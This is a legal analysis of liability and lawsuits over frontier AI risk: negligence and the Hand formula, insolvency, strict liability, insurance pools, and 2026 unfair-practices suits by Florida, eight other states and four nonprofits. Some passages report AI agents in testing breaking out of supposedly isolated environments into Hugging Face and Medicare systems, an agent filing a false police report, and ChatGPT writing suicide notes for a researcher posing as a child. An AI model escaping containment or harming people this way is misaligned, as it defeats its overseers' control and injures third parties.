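California legislators had debated the same question two years earlier. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to undergo an annual audit. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum first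 penalty would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said Congress should regulate frontier safety. Anthropic asked California to rely less on enforcement before harm occurred and more on liability afterwards. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

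After the veto of SB 1047, people injured by a California developer's carelessness could still sue under existing negligence law, but they had to rely on the general law to show what reasonable care required. The bill would have directed courts to compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, and let the attorney general enforce a duty of care similar to the one in negligence law.

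### The Hand formula

Courts rarely put a number on reasonable care, but many lawyers explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L.

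In a hypothetical case, a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and more testing would remove the risk. The expected loss is $10 million, so the formula would require the developer to pay for the tests if they cost $5 million, but not if they cost $20 million. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

As long as the developer can pay the full $10 billion, negligence law gives it a financial reason to run the tests that are justified under the formula, because skipping them saves $5 million but adds an expected $10 million in damages.

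Judges do not usually ask jurors to do this calculation, and nobody knows the probabilities for frontier models well enough to do it precisely. Honest experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. That disagreement matters less when the possible loss is enormous, because even a very low estimate can justify substantial precautions. If the loss would be $1 trillion, a 0.001 percent chance of it justifies spending up to $10 million to prevent it.

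### Why insolvency weakens the incentive

If the possible damage rises to $1 trillion and the probability stays at 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the Hand formula requires the developer to take a precaution that costs $300 million. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 0.1 percent of $100 billion, or $100 million. If it considers only liability, the developer expects to save $200 million by leaving the precaution out. If the disaster happens, at least $900 billion of the loss falls on the victims, their own insurers and governments.

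These figures are illustrative, and some developers are worth far more. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic was raising money at a $900 billion valuation. A company worth that much would have nearly the right incentive in the trillion-dollar example, but victims could not count on collecting anything close to its valuation. Investors value an AI company mainly for its future profits, which could vanish after a catastrophe. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, get paid from those assets before injured people do. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested.

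SB 3444 would have weakened the incentive further. A careless developer that met the bill's conditions would have had an expected liability of zero for the trillion-dollar disaster, instead of $100 million.

Insolvency can also lead a company to take more risks after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the lawsuits to finish. Because it has little left to lose, it may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a more powerful model that could earn enough to save it.

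### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that negligence is the wrong test for frontier models, because it makes a developer liable only for failing to take a precaution it should have taken. A model may develop dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, and then there may be no such precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm anyway, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

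Economists make the same point about driving. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk than if he took the short one. Negligence law does not make him pay for that extra risk if he drives carefully. Strict liability would, so he would take the scenic route only if it was worth the extra cost to him.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. The ruling shows that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a product. A frontier model is a harder case than such a drug because it has millions of harmless users. Ramakrishnan also accepts that courts sometimes decline to judge whether a whole activity is careless.

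Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits to other people. A developer earns only part of the value of the help its model gives to programmers and scientists, but it would pay for all the damage when someone misused that help. It would therefore have a reason to refuse a request for code that most users need for innocent purposes. Weil would encourage useful AI with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing that particular request.

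A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly, since finding flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair it. His doubt is more convincing for cybersecurity than for pathogens, because far fewer users have a legitimate need for dangerous help with pathogens.

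### Which rule works better when the company cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can make companies more careful than strict liability does when a disaster is large enough to bankrupt them, even though they pay more often under strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that causes such a disaster loses everything however careful it was. Under negligence, a careful developer has some chance of persuading a jury that it should not have to pay. That chance gives it a reason to be careful, and its lawyers can tell its managers that better testing might save the company.

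He illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The first three columns below use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
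| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society because they prevent $800 million more in expected damage than the advanced ones and cost only $150 million more. Under strict liability, though, the developer would choose the basic measures, because its total cost, including the expected payment, would be $60 million, compared with $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

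A negligence rule improves the result only if juries are lenient. If the advanced measures were certain to satisfy a jury, the developer would choose them, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive measures. If juries followed it strictly, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and staying with the basic measures and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives the company an additional incentive, but in his own example it is too weak to produce the care the law requires. He accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

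### Punitive damages for smaller incidents

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes to address insolvency by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, its developer would owe punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster, because the developer could never pay for the disaster itself.

In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's liability leaves $900 billion uncovered. At a probability of 0.1 percent, that is an expected loss of $900 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10 percent chance of causing a minor incident first, such as a failed attack that does $10 million in damage. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages for that incident, the developer's expected costs would rise by 10 percent of $9 billion, or $900 million. With the $100 million it already faced, its expected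 costs would total $1 billion, the full expected loss. The developer would then have a reason to pay for the $300 million precaution.

The arithmetic is correct, but existing law makes such an award very unlikely. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement for these cases. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution, and this one would be 900 times the ordinary damages. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not occurred, which is the number experts disagree about most. The scheme would not work if a model's first serious failure were the catastrophe, because a court would have no earlier incident to punish.

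### Product liability bills

Some legislators would instead apply product liability to AI. SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), set out rules for suing AI developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A deployer that substantially changed the product could be liable as if it were the developer. A federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 also treats AI systems as products.

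Such laws would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which could help families like the Raines a great deal. They would help less after a catastrophe, because a company without the money to pay for a trillion dollars of damage could not pay whether the claim was for negligence or product liability.

### Liability and the search for danger

The incentive not to look for risks exists under every form of liability, and makers of toxic substances have long had it. Ramakrishnan considers it especially worrying in AI because the companies have most of the expertise needed to understand the dangers.

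SB 3444 could have given developers another reason not to look for dangers. A developer lost the liability shield if it was reckless, and a company that had found a danger would be easier to call reckless than one that had never looked. The bill required developers to describe their tests, but not to make them thorough.

A company can use its investigations to show that it took reasonable care, and a developer that refused to test for an obvious danger would look careless to a jury. Abolishing liability would not remove the incentive to keep quiet about risks, because commercial pressure also discourages companies from publicising them. Strict liability would not remove it either, because proof that a company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages.

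Ramakrishnan suggests ways for legislatures to change the incentive. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had never used such evaluators. Personal liability would cover little of a trillion-dollar loss, but directors and officers would have something of their own to lose even when the company is close to bankruptcy.

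He doubts that such changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking the work. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he had called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that those abilities are emerging. His new position follows from the insolvency problem, since a rule that applies before release can require a $300 million precaution whether or not the company could pay for the disaster.

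### Compulsory insurance and pooled funds

Insurance would make more money available to victims. It could also make developers more careful if insurers charged more for riskier models or refused to cover them. According to PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that compulsory cover would be "a decent step" because insurers would have a reason to work out how large the risks are.

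Insurers have been cautious. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar loss. In November the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

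Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Hurricane Katrina, one of the costliest disasters ever for insurers, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, a tenth of the $1 trillion loss in the example. A legislature could require developers to buy $1 billion or $10 billion of cover, but probably not $1 trillion, because nobody would sell it.

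The nuclear industry offers a model for sharing larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a common fund. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, since it would have to help pay for their accidents.

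The Act also limits what the industry owes for one accident to about $16 billion, which comes from private insurance and the common fund. Congress would have to decide what to do about any larger loss. An AI fund with a similar limit would leave most of a trillion-dollar loss to the victims or to taxpayers. Nuclear plants, unlike frontier models, need a federal licence before they can operate. Weil told Politico that covering the largest AI risks with public money, without the kind of regulation that nuclear plants face, would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

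## Unfair-practices lawsuits against frontier AI companies

Damages and insurance pay for a disaster only after it has happened. In ten lawsuits since June 2026, American states and nonprofits have asked courts to step in earlier by ordering AI developers to stop or change what they are doing. The plaintiffs rely mainly on statutes against unfair, deceptive or unlawful business practices, which legislatures wrote to protect consumers and honest competitors.

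| | Florida | Eight other states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of suit | 1 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies |
| Main law | Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Each state's consumer protection law | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| Money sought | Penalties, damages and restitution | Penalties | None |
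| Order sought on new models | No development without independent safeguards | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No development or deployment |

These suits are the main attempt to apply existing law to frontier risk. Legislators deliberately left words like "unfair" broad so that they would cover new practices nobody had thought to ban. A state can also sue before any injured person comes forward. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, notes that in February 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the main tools for addressing AI.

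### What the statutes forbid

The federal model is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which only the FTC can enforce. Every state has its own version, which its attorney general enforces, and most states also let consumers sue.

*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the tests that Florida courts apply to deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. Courts also consider whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury and whether the practice's benefits outweigh the injury.

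Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the fault required is close to negligence. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. That is 200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53, but about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's value, which Florida puts at $850 billion.

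California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a company that breaks almost any other law in the course of business also breaks this one, even if the other law gives nobody a right to sue. Private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction or the return of their money, but not for damages.

### The claims about safety

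Florida's complaint compares what OpenAI told the public with what it allegedly knew. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and promoted it for managing health care. The state cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut safety testing from months to a week, after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

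OpenAI can cite its notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Such notices help less if an advertisement as a whole is misleading, because courts don't expect consumers to search for a disclaimer that corrects a prominent claim. "Safe by default" is also more specific than a general statement that OpenAI cares about safety.

Florida's statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, and much of the complaint describes suicides and shootings. The state can answer that it wants penalties for misleading consumers. It has also added negligence, product defect and fraud claims that don't depend on the statute. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying its models had repeatedly encouraged the two alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, according to Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

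The October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share large passages of text, but each sued in its own courts, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. They argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, its promises about safety research and its 12+ and 13+ age ratings. They also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, as do the families suing in California.

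*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that when the attorneys general announced the suits, Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Altman's recent remark that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. The remark may sway a jury, but it does little to prove deception because Altman acknowledged the harm publicly. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment after the October filings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

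### Children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check, and that OpenAI began collecting data with a user's first message, even if the user had no account.

Florida argues that breaking COPPA's federal rules is an unfair practice under state law, rather than suing under COPPA itself. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides the claim.

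What OpenAI knew may be a harder question. For a service aimed at a general audience, COPPA applies when the company actually knows it is collecting data from a child. Florida argues that widespread reporting about young users gave OpenAI that knowledge. But knowing that some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. Florida would have a stronger case if it found chats in which children gave their ages and showed that OpenAI kept the data anyway.

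### Iowa's count on testing agents

Iowa has brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers about the intrusion at Hugging Face. In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. The coalition told OpenAI to stop such tests until it showed that it could run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama also began investigating whether the tests broke the state's consumer protection laws.

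The unfair-practices count comes closest to addressing the conduct that worries people about frontier models, but it is also the hardest to fit into consumer law. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act covers unfair practices connected with the sale or advertisement of goods and services. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Sues General Motors for Illegal Business Practices* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a more typical case, in which the carmaker allegedly collected and sold drivers' data without telling them.

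If Iowa relies on that Act, OpenAI can argue that an internal test of an unreleased model involves no sale, and that the main victim was another AI company. Iowa could reply that OpenAI tests models to sell them. It could also argue that OpenAI advertised itself as careful while running dangerous tests without proper monitoring. The second argument is easier to prove, but it concerns what OpenAI told consumers, so it would not establish that careless testing is itself illegal.

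### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2011, Facebook settled such allegations by agreeing to an order that barred further misrepresentations. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order. The same reasoning can apply to a company's safety promise, even if no statute required the company to make it.

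Florida's complaint cites, for example, OpenAI's pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Florida alleges, based on *New Yorker* reporting, that the team received only 1 or 2 percent, mostly on the oldest machines. OpenAI later dissolved the team.

To win on this point, Florida would need to show that the pledge was specific, misleading, and likely to matter to consumers. The pledge was specific. But OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, so the company can argue that it still had time to keep the pledge when it closed the team. Even if OpenAI broke the pledge, that would not necessarily make it deceptive. The state would have a stronger claim if OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or went on using it to reassure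 the public after deciding not to keep it.

Florida may find it hardest to prove that the pledge mattered to consumers. A parent choosing a homework tool would care about a claim that it is safe for teenagers, but may never have heard of superalignment. Business customers who read safety reports might be more likely to rely on such a pledge. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they affected a sale. Consumer law can still cover older statements, and it applies in states without a frontier AI statute.

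Even if the states prove deception, a court would usually order the company to stop making the false claim, correct it or pay a penalty. False claims to parents would not by themselves justify an order to stop developing new models.

### Florida's request for a temporary injunction

On 28 September Florida asked the court for an order that would take effect before trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop developing models without independent safeguards, keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and stop collecting young children's data without parental consent. OpenAI would also have to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, prolonging conversations to hold users' attention and using human-like features such as first-person language.

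Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI answered that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That is a good answer to the argument about consent, because a company can support a rule that binds all its competitors without agreeing to stop alone.

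OpenAI also announced that it had paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A voluntary pause does not usually end a case, since the company could resume, but it makes an immediate court order look less urgent. Florida also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

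The request was still pending in mid-November. Courts often give public authorities more latitude than private plaintiffs in suits to stop a continuing breach of a statute, so Florida might well obtain an order about advertising or children's data. The order on new models would be much harder to get, because it would put a Florida state judge in charge of research that OpenAI mostly does in California.

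### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies do not fully understand their models and cannot reliably control them. It cites the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions and other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

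The nonprofits accuse the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance. In California, this broadly means something that affects many people at once by damaging health or interfering with the use of property. Swenson reports that the nonprofits allege both a danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. Private people can normally sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury. The nonprofits may be able to avoid that rule by treating the nuisance as an "unlawful" business practice.

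Courts disagree about how far nuisance law applies to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, because it thought the doctrine would then have no clear limit. The California decision helps the nonprofits, but it concerned paint that was already in people's homes, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened.

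Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told potential investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

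These statements make it difficult for the companies to call the danger imaginary or deny that they knew about it. They are weaker evidence of wrongdoing by any one company. Amodei's 25 percent was an estimate for AI as a whole, and he could believe it while also believing that Anthropic makes disaster less likely. The warning to investors appeared in a securities filing, where the law requires a company to disclose serious risks. The statements would also weaken a claim that the companies hid the danger of extinction, which may be one reason the nonprofits rely on nuisance.

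The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No formal answer or ruling has appeared publicly yet. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first responses may not be due until mid-December.

### Standing and lost money

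A plaintiff needs standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. California once let almost anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses, voters restricted private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state can sue without showing such a loss.

The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. Their best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. California's Supreme Court held that such costs can count as lost money if an organisation incurs them to protect its existing mission rather than to prepare for the lawsuit.

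The companies can cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes. That ruling governs federal courts and does not overturn California's interpretation of its own statute, so a trial judge in San Francisco should still follow *Aetna*.

The evidence may differ among the four groups. Public Citizen could show that it took staff off unrelated consumer campaigns. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on this subject, so it may find it harder to prove that the companies forced it to divert money from other work. The case can continue if one of the groups has standing.

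### Proving a harm that has not happened

The Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. The nonprofits can therefore seek an injunction before a catastrophe happens, but they must show that the danger is real enough to justify one.

Courts act most readily when the danger is specific. In April a San Francisco judge ordered an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account to stay blocked after the man's former girlfriend said she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order concerned one known person and required almost nothing of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account.

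A better precedent for the nonprofits is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site and remove the chemicals because of the danger of explosions and leaks, although no serious accident had occurred. One judge wrote separately that a more severe harm should justify an injunction at a lower probability. This reasoning resembles the Hand formula and would favour the nonprofits if the possible harm is human extinction.

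But the judges in *Wilsonville* could examine particular chemicals, soil and a village next to the site. Nobody can yet trace an equally clear path from one company's next model to mass deaths. The nonprofits' best evidence is the recent intrusions, which support an order to improve containment more directly than an order to stop all development.

An order before trial would be even harder to get. Under the federal test, a plaintiff must show that they are likely to win, that they face irreparable injury in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. Local News Matters reports that a judge applied this test to Musk's case against OpenAI in 2025, and that Musk failed to meet it. California's courts use a similar test, and they would have to weigh the danger against the benefits that the five companies' customers expect from new models.

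### Whether a judge should decide

The companies can argue that California's legislature already chose how to deal with catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, which requires disclosure but lets development continue. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct that the legislature has permitted.

The nonprofits can also rely on *Cel-Tech*, because the court held that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. SB 53 does not make a model lawful once its developer has published a safety framework, and it leaves duties under other laws in place. The nonprofits' reading of the statute therefore seems the better one.

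The companies have a stronger argument about remedies. California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition case if it would require them to make complex economic policy. An injunction must also be clear enough for a company to know whether it is obeying. A judge who banned "new models" would have to decide whether the ban covered a security update, a smaller version of an old model or a research prototype. The eight states' condition that models be aligned with human values is even less clear, since there is no accepted test of alignment.

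The nonprofits can reply that judges have supervised difficult institutions before, including California's prison health system, and could appoint experts to help. A narrower order would also address much of the objection. For example, a judge could require outside inspection of test environments without deciding whether society should build more capable AI.

### Free-speech defences

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so OpenAI has little free-speech defence if the states prove that its claims about teenagers' safety were false. It has a better defence against Florida's request to keep every minor off ChatGPT. The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Florida's request looks closer to the video game ban because it would stop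 teenagers from using ChatGPT for homework and news as well as for harmful material.

The companies can argue that models produce speech and that an order blocking their release is therefore a prior restraint. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which ban speech before anyone has heard it. The nonprofits can answer that they object to systems that break into computers and might help someone make weapons, whatever opinions those systems express. They could also cite Judge Conway's refusal in *Garcia* to assume that a chatbot's output is speech.

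That reply works well for a restriction on autonomous agents or dangerous tests, but it is less convincing for a ban on all new models, which would also block a model that only wrote essays.

The companies could also object that the nonprofits are using executives' public warnings against them. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows courts to use a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. The nonprofits can similarly use the warnings to show what the companies knew.
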